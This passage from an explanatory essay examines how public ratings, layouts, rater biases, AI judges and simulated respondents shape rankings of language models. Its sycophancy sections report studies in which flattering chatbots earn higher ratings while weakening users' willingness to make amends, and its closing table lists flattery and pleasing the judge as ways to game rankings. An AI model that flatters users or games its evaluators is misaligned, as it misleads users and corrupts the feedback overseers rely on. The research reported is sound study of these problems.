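However well a sample is drawn, researchers must choose which population it should represent. In January 2025, 77% of Americans under 30 used language models, compared with 28% of those aged 65 and over, according to Rainie. A sample of all adults therefore gives older people much more weight than a sample of users would.

This could change the winner in the rice example. Suppose that 65% of adults under 55 use chatbots and 35% of older adults do, roughly in line with Elon's figures. Younger users then make up 39% of all adults and older users 14%. If the older users resemble panel members, A's share among users is

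[(0.39 × 60%) + (0.14 × 40%)] / 0.53 ≈ 55%

So 55% of users prefer A, but only 49% of all adults do. The raw survey result of 54% was close to the figure for users, and weighting moved it further away, to 52%. A sample that is biased relative to the whole population can still represent a product's users fairly well.

A company that wants to improve its chatbot has good reason to start with its users. They know what they need from it, and their choices are less likely to reflect the novelty of a first conversation. The company might even give more weight to people who use the chatbot more, which would bring it closer to Arena's system, where frequent voters count more. Most conversations probably come from a minority of users, since 34% of users in the Elon survey used language models at least daily, while 48% used them less than several times a week.

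For measuring political slant, a sample of all adults is better than a sample of current users. A chatbot that influences how its users vote affects everyone who lives under the resulting government. Enock and Margetts point out that people also see AI answers without looking for them, because search engines now place AI summaries above their results. A survey of current users also leaves out anyone who tried a chatbot, found its answers poor and stopped using it, which makes the models look better than they are.

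The population of users is also growing, so a leaderboard weighted to match this year's users will describe next year's less well, particularly if the newcomers are older or less confident with technology. Evaluators can avoid choosing a single population by asking raters how often they use chatbots and publishing separate results for regular users, occasional users and everyone else. On Prolific, however, a sample of 2,000 would contain only about 150 people who had never used one, so researchers who want to know what non-users think would have to recruit most of them elsewhere.

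## How questions and raters distort the scores

Even a perfect random sample of the right population gives ratings that depend on how strict people are, the wording of the question and what else is on the screen. To separate these influences, statisticians write each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + quality of the answer + severity of the rater + the rater's particular taste + noise

Suppose ratings on a five-point scale average 3.2, and the answer that says to throw the leftover rice away is 0.6 points better than a typical answer. One reader is strict and rates everything 0.5 points lower than other people do. She likes short answers, which adds 0.4 to her rating of this one, but she is tired and skims it, which subtracts 0.7. Her rating is 3.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 3.0.

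When the same person rates both answers in a pair, their severity cancels out because it affects everything they rate. The comparison still reflects their taste, which is their reaction to each particular answer.

### What averaging removes

The reliability of a rating is the share of its variance that comes from differences between the answers. If that share is 0.3 for a single rater, severity, taste and noise make up the other 0.7. Averaging k independent raters divides the 0.7 by k and leaves the 0.3 alone:

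reliability of the average = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 / k)

If a single rater's reliability is 0.30, averaging three raters raises it to 0.56 and averaging ten raises it to 0.81. These figures come from a version of the Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) tested the formula on a well-known dataset in which 13 people had rated how similar 353 pairs of words were. The reliability was 0.59 for one rater and 0.95 for the average of 13. In two new sets of ratings collected for the paper, the corresponding figures were 0.57 and 0.94.

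Now suppose that all raters give a bonus to confident answers, whether or not they are good. The bonus depends on the answer, so it is the same for every rater and averaging doesn't reduce it. If quality accounts for 0.2 of the variance in single ratings and the bonus for 0.1, and the two are unrelated, the result is:

| Raters per answer | Reliability | Share of variance due to quality |
|---|---|---|
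| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Validity is the extent to which a score reflects what it is supposed to measure. In this example, reliability approaches 1, but a third of the differences between average scores will always come from confidence. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal the problem, because people who share a bias agree with one another.

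Averaging also removes differences in taste, which are not errors. As with the slant scores, a middling average can come from readers who agree or from readers who are sharply divided, and adding raters won't show which. If the same people rated the answers again a month later, the noise would change, but most of their differences in taste would remain. A study that collects only one rating per person for each answer can't separate noise from differences in taste.

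Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing the reliability of both single ratings and averages. When single ratings are unreliable but averages are reliable, individuals vary widely around a stable average. On subjective topics, the public's opinions may actually vary this way.

### One task in five layouts

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) showed how much the layout of a task can change people's judgements. They had 917 Americans from Prolific label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Every tweet received three labels of each kind in each layout.

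| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

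People used both labels least often when the labels were on one screen, a layout Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common because it needs the fewest clicks. Surveys have the same problem with tick-all-that-apply lists, where people mark the first option or two that fit and hardly look at the rest. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 27% to 34% across layouts, even though the tweets were identical. There is no correct rate to compare these figures with, so the higher ones aren't necessarily more accurate.

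In the last two layouts, people checked up to 50 tweets for one label and then went through them again for the other. Each label was less common when it came second, and Kern and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired. They also cite an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which the share of tweets labelled as hate speech was 46.6% when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

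Labelling a tweet is different from rating a chatbot's answer, but studies of chatbots also ask several questions in a row. Their results may be more sensitive to layout, because wording and order affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts. In surveys with a grid of similar questions, some people tick the same column all the way down, which researchers call straightlining. This could explain part of the correlation between PARETO's seven statements. Someone who ticks "agree" throughout calls an answer both fair and biased, and the statement about bias fitted least well with the others.

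### Position and effort

The positions of two answers can affect which one people choose. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human preferences between models' answers, favoured the second answer by 5.1%. If that means 52.55% against 47.45%, a model whose answers always appeared second would gain about 18 points on the Elo-type scale. The bias may be smaller, since the stronger models may have appeared second more often. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which collected judgements in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the answers swapped, and on average more than 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same. The direction of the bias also varies, since voters in Arena's newer battles favoured the answer on the left.

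Eckman and colleagues describe several shortcuts that people take in surveys. Eye-tracking studies have found that respondents don't read every option in a long list, and shortcuts become more common as a survey gets longer. Respondents often skip the instructions and rarely click on a definition, especially if they think they know what the word means. A researcher who defines "helpful" in a pop-up as "accurate and complete" may get ratings based on whatever each rater thinks the word means.

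Some raters do pay attention, but noticing one fault can lead them to report others that probably aren't there. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) secretly replaced some answers with the same model's answer to a different request. Their raters, also from Prolific, scored the misplaced answer lower than the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the misplaced answers as containing more factual errors and contradictions, although neither depends on what the user had asked.

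### Confident answers hide their mistakes

In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group rate 900 texts from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important, while another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. AI models wrote most of the texts, which included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Part of that difference may arise because the checkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). If people often miss an error, its measured effect on the rating will be too small.

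The second experiment tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write in either an authoritative tone or a cautious, uncertain one. They then carefully checked 300 answers for each kind of error and compared their results with the raters' judgements. The raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the raters reported more.

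Quality ratings correlated with ratings of assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). These correlations don't show which caused which, since a good answer may also seem more assertive. The experiment with hidden instructions is better evidence of a bias, although the researchers' own checks weren't fully independent. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But the bias comes from readers, and the laypeople who accepted GPT-3's inaccurate medical advice had much the same difficulty.

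### Answers that take the user's side

People can also rate an answer higher because it tells them they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged in the wrong in a dispute, and read an AI-written reply that either supported or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

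Participants rated the supportive replies higher for quality in all three experiments, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, with the smallest difference in the live chats. The study's margins of error imply that individual ratings in those chats typically differed from the average by about 1.4 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user's rating of the supportive chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen user's rating of the critical one about 59% of the time, which would correspond to a lead of a little over 60 points on a leaderboard.

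The supportive replies also made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. This is most clearly a bad result in the two imagined disputes, because outsiders had already blamed the person. In the live chats, the model was given only one side of the story, and some participants may have deserved support.

Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral reply for comparison because test readers often took neutral replies as support. Their results therefore can't show whether people reward flattery or punish criticism. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three had instructions that made them mildly flattering, strongly flattering or "objective" (putting accuracy before agreement while staying respectful). The fourth had no such instructions, so that the model's normal behaviour served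 as a middle condition. Each of 200 people from Prolific discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

On five-point scales, the objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the normal one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the normal one. In three sets of test questions, the normal version already gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, so extra flattery may have had little room to raise the ratings. But with only about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a gain of a quarter of a point.

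Naveed and Fain also tested the four versions on questions that often attract false answers, while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the normal version and 8.7% for the strongly flattering one. The most accurate version under pressure was also the least popular. This doesn't show that people preferred wrong answers, because the policy questions they discussed had no correct answer, and the instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it disagreed.

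Another experiment did find a preference for flattery over neutrality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a clear majority, which may be why this experiment found an advantage for flattery that didn't appear in Naveed and Fain's ratings.

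### Why partisans preferred neutral answers

The slant study's rerun seems to contradict these results. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats and Republicans both rated unslanted answers higher in quality than answers that favoured their own party.

Political slant, unlike flattery, can't please everyone at once. In PARETO, each side gave an average score of about 0.75 to an argument for its own position and 0.48 to one for the other side. A one-sided answer therefore averaged about 0.61 across both sides, while the balanced answer averaged nearly 0.69, although each side liked its own argument best. In a public rating, much of this preference for one's own side cancels out, as differences in taste do. But a chatbot that flatters users adapts to each of them, so nearly all of them give the same model a higher score.

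This also helps to explain why an instruction to be neutral improved the answers' ratings in the original slant study, and why respondents were more likely to trust those answers, as Stanford GSB reports. But it can't explain why partisans in the rerun preferred neutral answers to ones on their own side. The survey may have contributed by asking people to look for bias, which could have led them to treat balance as part of quality. Unlike PARETO's participants, they also read two answers together, which made it easier to notice an argument that one answer had left out.

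The subject probably matters as well. Cheng's chatbot told people whether they had treated a friend or relative badly, while an answer about the death penalty doesn't judge the reader. Raters probably favour agreement most when an answer judges their own behaviour, and least when they compare answers to a neutral question about public policy, so neither pattern should be treated as universal. Researchers could test part of this explanation by showing all raters the same political answers and asking only half of them about bias before they rate the quality.

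### Telling raters that an AI wrote the text

In Cheng's second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants rated the same replies 0.64 points higher for quality when they believed a person had written them. The AI label didn't make the replies any less persuasive.

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) found a similar preference in rephrased text, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters couldn't tell human and AI writing apart without labels, but they favoured text marked "Human Generated" by more than 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. According to *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an AI label makes readers consider a text less accurate but has limited effects beyond that.

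The penalty for an AI label doesn't always appear. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each of 254 people one of two very short stories, labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or with no author given. The labels had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, originality or enjoyment, although readers thought the stories labelled as human-written had taken far longer to write. With about 85 people per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 0.3 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a small penalty.

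In a comparison of only AI answers, telling readers that an AI wrote them doesn't change the ranking if the label lowers every score by the same half a point. The label matters when researchers compare models with people, such as doctors, or report the share of the public that approves of a model's answers. Company names could distort a ranking more, because each would affect only one company's models, which is a good reason for Arena, HUMAINE and the slant study to hide them.

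### Remedies from survey research

Eckman and colleagues recommend several remedies from survey practice. The shorter list in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, 2025) is to recruit many different raters, pay them adequately, write instructions at an eighth-grade reading level, keep the screens simple, test everything in advance and document it. Researchers have tried only some of these remedies on ratings of models' answers.

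Randomising the order of the answers is the easiest step to justify, because it turns a bias towards one model into noise, which more raters can average out. Evaluators can measure any remaining effect of order by swapping the answers in a comparison, as *PARIKSHA* does. Eckman and colleagues suggest randomising the order of the items too, because an extreme item can make the next one seem milder.

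Trap items have also detected inattention in people rating models' answers. Hosking's misplaced answers work better for this than a question about visiting space, because a rater has to read both the request and the answer to notice the mismatch. But a rater who notices it can still overlook a factual error.

Survey researchers have long pretested questions by asking a few people to explain how they understand each one, revising the wording and then trying it on a small sample. HUMAINE's pilot did something similar for ratings of AI. The halo effect in HUMAINE's later ratings suggests that a pretest can remove a bad question without getting people to judge each quality separately.

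The evidence for putting each question on its own screen comes from Kern's study of tweet labelling. Beck and colleagues also tested a "don't know" option on tweets. Fewer than 3% of labellers chose it, and it didn't change the overall results. Raters might choose it more often when judging chatbots, and offering it could help to explain the many ties on HUMAINE's question about trust.

The advice to keep tasks short comes mainly from survey research, and signs of fatigue in Kern's experiment support it. Survey researchers also record how long people spend on each screen and warn those who go too fast. In one survey experiment, these warnings slowed people down without making them quit. In 2024, Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on reading level in labelling tasks.

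If researchers record raters' age, education and other traits, they can see who disagrees and weight the results, as HUMAINE does. Eckman describes a related method for training data, called PAIR, which copies the labels of underrepresented groups until the dataset matches the population. Neither method corrects a bias that all groups share.

Publishing the exact questions, their order and the recruitment method lets others find problems with the ratings, though it doesn't directly improve them. In the United States, polling firms that had joined a transparency scheme were more accurate than those that hadn't, perhaps because careful firms were more willing to join. A standard disclosure form would also have made clear who took part in the slant study.

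If evaluators try to help raters by showing them an AI's assessment of each answer, the ratings may partly reflect that assessment. Research on labelling has found that people who check a suggested label often trust it too much and fail to correct its mistakes.

Better questions and more careful raters may not remove shared preferences for confidence and flattery. Arena's style control adjusts for length and formatting, but a program can't count misplaced confidence as easily as headings. Evaluators could follow Hosking's example and have experts check a few hundred answers, including confident and cautious versions with the same content. Comparing how the public rates those versions would show how much confidence affects ratings when accuracy stays the same.

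## How public ratings compare with automated benchmarks and AI judges

A developer may want to score dozens of trial versions of a model before releasing one. Public ratings cost money and take at least a day to collect, while fixed tests and AI judges can score all the versions overnight. These automated scores can replace public ratings only if they reproduce them, and some of the evidence that they do is weaker than its headline figures suggest.

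### Test scores and human preferences

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared 160 automated benchmarks with people's preferences, using four versions of Llama 2, a chat model that Meta released in 2023. On a seven-point scale, 2,104 paid annotators compared Llama 2's answers with those of GPT-3.5. At least three people judged each of 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, which covered requests such as how to make minestrone.

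The versions that scored higher on most benchmarks also got higher ratings from the annotators. But most benchmarks had no correlation with ratings of open question answering or of help with language, such as making a complaint about a parking space sound friendlier. The correlation was negative for safety and for prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to push into bad behaviour, or that the safety tests may be poor.

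The main weakness is that the four versions differ mostly in size, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models do better at nearly everything, so any two measures that improve with size will correlate, just as shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren.

Schaeffer and colleagues used only four models, which can be ranked in just 24 orders. A benchmark unrelated to human preferences therefore has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the annotators' order exactly. They compared 160 benchmarks with 55 categories of human rating, and about 370 of those 8,800 pairs would match perfectly by chance. They also found that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations, and interpret these as separate kinds of ability. But data from four models can't yield more than three dimensions, because four scores can differ from their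 average in only three independent ways.

Schaeffer and colleagues then predicted each model's human ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three models. The predictions were fairly accurate, but the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from so small a sample. The study is good evidence that benchmark scores and human ratings both distinguish a small model from one ten times its size, but it provides little evidence about how people would rate two leading models whose test scores are a point apart.

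In HUMAINE's newer public ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, but it came 13th on HELM. Petrova and colleagues call this a dramatic disparity between technical accuracy and human preference. They give the HELM result in one sentence and don't say which version of HELM they used or how many models it ranked.

If HELM had ranked the same 28 models, and the two sets of scores followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, the public's favourite would come 13th or lower on HELM only about 2% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this would happen nearly 20% of the time. The contrast is therefore evidence against a very close match between HELM and the public, but it is compatible with a moderate one. Comparing all the models on both lists would be far more informative. Even then, the match could not be perfect, because many of HUMAINE's models are statistically tied.

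Few HUMAINE conversations involve technical work, so a low correlation wouldn't mean that either ranking was wrong. The mismatch in the Oxford medical trial is more worrying, because models' scores on exam questions hardly predicted how well people did with a model's help on the same medical conditions.

### What it means for a judge to agree with people

An AI judge reads the same answers as a human rater, so evaluators can compare their verdicts directly. They have several ways to do it:

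- Agreement per item is the share of answers on which the judge and a person give the same verdict, sometimes corrected for the agreement that chance would produce.
- Rank correlation measures whether the judge puts the models in the same order as people do. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.
- A human baseline shows whether the judge agrees with people as often as people agree with one another.

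An AI judge can have a high rank correlation with public ratings and still get many individual comparisons wrong. Suppose that people prefer model A's answer to model B's in 60% of comparisons, and that the judge reverses a quarter of these verdicts at random. It will favour A in (0.75 × 60%) + (0.25 × 40%) = 55% of comparisons. The judge still ranks A first, but a quarter of its verdicts are wrong and A's lead has fallen from 20 percentage points to 10.

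A judge can also get the ranking right while ignoring part of the public. Suppose 70% of adults under 55 and 45% of older adults prefer A. If the younger group makes up 60% of the population, A's overall share is again 60%. A judge that exactly copies the younger group will put A first with 70%, but the ranking won't show that most older adults prefer B.

Measuring agreement on each item would reveal both problems, but the result has to be compared with how often people agree with each other. Agreeing with a typical person 75% of the time is good for a judge if two people also agree 75% of the time, but poor if they agree 95% of the time. Some disagreement is also reasonable. Chouldechova (2025) points out that evaluators usually combine several human ratings into one "gold label" per item, even when the instructions allow more than one sensible reading. A judge that chooses another sensible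 rating then appears to be wrong.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI judges often differ systematically from people. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that these biases may depend on the type of answer and the scoring method.

An AI judge may sometimes pick the better answer even when it predicts the public's vote poorly. Petrova and colleagues cite work by Junlong Li and others in which people were less sensitive to errors and favoured answers that shared their stance, while advanced models put more weight on correctness and avoiding harm. A judge with those priorities would probably choose the blunt answer about the leftover rice, which is the better advice, even if the public preferred the friendly one.

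### AI graders of political bias

This defence of the AI judge is weakest on political questions of value, which have no correct answer. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall compared AI graders with the respondents in their slant study and concluded that models are poor at predicting whether a person will find another model's answer biased. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the graders and respondents often disagreed, but gives no figure. AI companies nevertheless use such graders to test their own models for bias.

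OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes one of these tests. It has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in tone. GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's own models, gives each answer a bias score from 0 to 1. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
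- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138, the worst of the four models tested, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The result for o3 fits its strong left slant in the slant study, but one model is weak evidence that the grader and the public agree. OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers that the company had written to illustrate its own standard of objectivity. That check can show whether the grader applies this standard, but not whether Democrats or Republicans share it.

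OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most responses aren't about politics, so the percentage would be small even if political answers were often biased. For example, if one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic tests a model's political even-handedness by giving it pairs of similar requests from opposing political sides and checking whether it treats both alike. The company used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to the eWeek article *Anthropic*. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

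Because Claude models had done the grading, Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude marked down, in which one answer merely said that the issue was complex or one side got a better argued case than the other. Evasive answers are also a problem for human ratings of slant, and how much they matter depends partly on the grader.

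The two companies' graders still agreed on most pairs. Anthropic's *political-neutrality-eval*, the code and notes for the test, puts the agreement with GPT-5 at 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 85% in a similar exercise with human graders. But the six models' average score was about 90%. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance, divides the agreement beyond that level by the most there could be:

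(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

If those pass rates applied to the pairs in the check, the graders' agreement would be a little over halfway between chance and perfect. Two AI graders could agree perfectly with each other and still disagree with people, because similar training data may have given both the same biases.

Two tests of "bias" ranked Grok very differently. Grok 4 came second on even-handedness in Anthropic's test, while respondents in the slant study's 2025 rerun placed Grok furthest left among the major models. Both results can be right, because a model may help conservatives and liberals equally well when they ask for an essay and still lean left when someone asks a neutral question.

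Hall calls the companies' tests serious and well thought out, but doubts that a model can detect biases it acquired in training, or that the public will trust companies to grade themselves. Using a competitor's model as a second grader partly addresses the concern about self-grading. Having Democrats, Republicans and independents rate a sample of the answers would test the AI grader.

### OvertonBench: an AI judge trained on examples from each rater

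In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings and then tested whether an AI could predict them. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable. It measures how many of those views an answer represents.

The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans through Prolific. Each person took three of 60 questions, 15 of which came from the slant study. They wrote their own view, then rated how fully each of eight models' answers represented it, from 1 to 5. Finally, they voted on statements by other participants, and software grouped people who had voted alike. A model covers a group's view if the group rates its answer at least 4 on average, and the model's score is the share of views it covers.

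On gun control, for example, the software found six views. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws, held by 61% of participants, and a mixed position, held by 5%, would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by the share of people who hold it, and would give the same answer about 0.66. The 1,208 people answered three questions each, and every question had about 60 participants, so about three people held the mixed position. One person's rating can therefore determine whether a small group is judged to feel represented.

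The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average. Even combining all eight models' best results would have covered only 69% of the views. On the questions shared with the slant study, o4-mini covered the most views, although respondents in that study found it one of the most slanted models. Across the seven models in both studies, those with more coverage tended to look more slanted, but with so few models the correlation of 0.41 could easily be due to chance.

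Stray and colleagues object that this score always rises when an answer includes another perspective. Their own measure, equal approval, can fall if the addition annoys another group or makes the answer tediously long.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict individual ratings on the 15 political questions. Their main result is a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, which they present as evidence that the automated version is a practical substitute. They calculated it by replacing one model's human ratings with predictions, ranking all eight models again, and repeating the process for each model, so seven of the eight scores in every ranking still came from human ratings.

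The table shows what happens when all eight scores are predictions.

| Model | Score from people | Predicted score | Rank from people | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.289 | 0.226 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.282 | 0.292 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 | 6 | 5 |
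| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 | 8 | 7 |

The usual formula for rank correlation squares the difference between each model's two ranks and adds up the squares, which gives 62 here. For n models the correlation is 1 minus six times that sum, divided by n(n² − 1):

1 − (6 × 62) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.26

Most of the gap between 0.26 and 0.88 comes from the method. Moving one model to a random position in the human ranking produces a ranking that still has an average correlation of 0.84 with the original, so 0.88 is only slightly better than placing that model at random.

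The judge's errors only partly explain the low figure, because most of the human scores are close together and a second sample of people might have ranked the models differently too. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's move from seventh place to first is an error a developer would want to know about before choosing a model.

Gemini's predictions of single ratings were also only a little better than a simple alternative. Gemini was given what each person had written and how that person had rated other models' answers to the same question, and its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Simply using the average of the person's seven other ratings was off by 0.70. Accuracy differed slightly between supporters of different parties, but the researchers found no difference by sex or ethnicity.

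Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the automated score to narrow down candidates before a full human study. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, adds that evaluators should check AI judges against people, especially on views unfamiliar to the judge. This check matters most for the smallest groups in a survey, which also have the fewest human ratings to check against.

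### The public's rankings against a company's rules

OpenAI has also used an AI judge to compare the public's preferences with its own written rules. In August 2025 it published a project called collective alignment, in which about 1,000 people from several countries ranked different answers to the same prompts. A model then ranked those answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings largely agreed. OpenAI examined the disagreements and changed some of its rules but kept others.

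Here the AI judge applies the company's rules, and the public's rankings are a check on those rules. The judge and the public may disagree because people object to a rule, the judge has misapplied it, or too few people ranked that set of answers. Only the first is a reason to rewrite the rule. Asking staff who know the rules well to rank the disputed answers would help separate the first two.

### Simulated respondents

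Some researchers and companies use a language model to simulate survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, such as a 60-year-old Republican in Ohio, and ask how that person would answer. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) review the evidence in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*. In some settings, simulated answers come close to the human average at almost no cost. In others, they are biased or nearly identical for every simulated person, and it is hard to predict which questions will have these problems.

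The result also depends on the set-up. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Cummins with 252 combinations of models, prompts and settings. In one published application, the correlation between patterns in the human and the simulated data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, depending on the combination. The Oxford trial is another reason for caution, because its simulated patients did far better than the real ones.

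In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested four ways of simulating respondents on three American survey questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. On average, the simulations missed the true figure by 35% to 86%. A crude baseline, which reused people's food intake from the day before and picked the other answers at random, missed by 24%.

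A method called rectification uses a small human sample to estimate the model's error and subtract it. In the rice example, 70% of 10,000 simulated adults might pick answer A over the other answer. The researchers then ask 100 real people, and 52 pick A. They also simulate the same 100 people, and 68 of the simulations pick A. The model has overstated A's support by 16 points for this sample, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 16 = 54%.

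The researchers can also give the simulated answers less weight. If λ (lambda) is that weight, between 0 and 1, the general formula is:

estimate = λ × (simulated share for everyone) + (real share among the 100) − λ × (simulated share among the 100)

A weight of 0 leaves the model out, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction above. The best weight depends on how well the simulations predict individual answers. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.3 between the 100 people's real and simulated answers.

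| Method | Weight on simulated answers | Estimate for A | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | – | 70% | 0.9 points, ignoring bias |
| 100 people alone | 0 | 52.0% | 9.8 points |
| Rectified, best weight | 0.32 | 52.6% | 9.3 points |
| Rectified, full weight | 1 | 54.0% | 11.3 points |

The simulation alone looks extremely precise but is probably far from the truth. Rectification removes the bias, but the margin of error hardly improves, because nearly all the reliable information comes from the 100 people. With the best weight, the model adds about as much precision as ten extra respondents would. If the model is given full weight, its errors make the estimate less precise than one based on the 100 people alone.

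Krsteski and colleagues found much the same. Their main claim is that 100 human responses bring the error below 5%. When the researchers chose the best weight, the average error was below 5% for three of the four ways of simulating respondents and 5.35% for the fourth. On single questions, the error reached 7.65%. With full weight, the averages were between 7% and 19%.

Most of the accuracy comes from the 100 people's answers. The question about living standards has six options and a true average of 3.16. If individual answers typically differ from that average by 1.2, a random sample of 100 people would miss it by about 3% without any AI. The best weights in the study averaged between 0.05 and 0.30, and they improved precision by as much as adding 1 to 14 people would.

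The study covered only averages for the whole population, in English and in the United States. Krsteski and colleagues drew the 100 people at random from the same participants whose average they wanted to estimate. If the 100 came from an opt-in panel, rectification would move the estimate towards the panel's opinion instead of the public's. In one test on the diet question, a correction for the whole population increased the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%, although it reduced the error in the six other groups examined.

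Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the method on two larger surveys. With the same number of people assigned to each question, it reduced the average squared error by only 3.6% and 1.5%. For 26 of 68 questions in one survey and 40 of 133 in the other, the best weight for the simulated answers was zero, meaning they did not improve the estimate. The reductions rose to 11.4% and 10.5% when they assigned more people to the questions that the model predicted badly. Under their rule, a question with four times the remaining variance gets twice as many people.

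None of these surveys asked people to rate AI answers. A leaderboard would also need a new sample of human ratings for each new model, because an AI judge's error may differ from model to model. In OvertonBench, the judge underestimated the scores of the seven models other than Claude by about 0.03 on average. Adding 0.03 to its prediction for Claude would have raised it from 0.33 to 0.36, but people gave Claude 0.23.

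### Cost, repeatability and gaming

| | Cost of adding a model | Repeatability | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Computing time | High with the same questions and settings | Training on the questions |
| AI judge | Computing time | High with one set-up, lower across set-ups | Learning what the judge rewards |
| Public ratings | About £2,500 on HUMAINE | Limited by the sample, and tastes may change | Private testing, flattery, pleasing style |
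| Rectified simulation | Nearly as many people as a survey | Limited by the human sample | Both of the previous rows |

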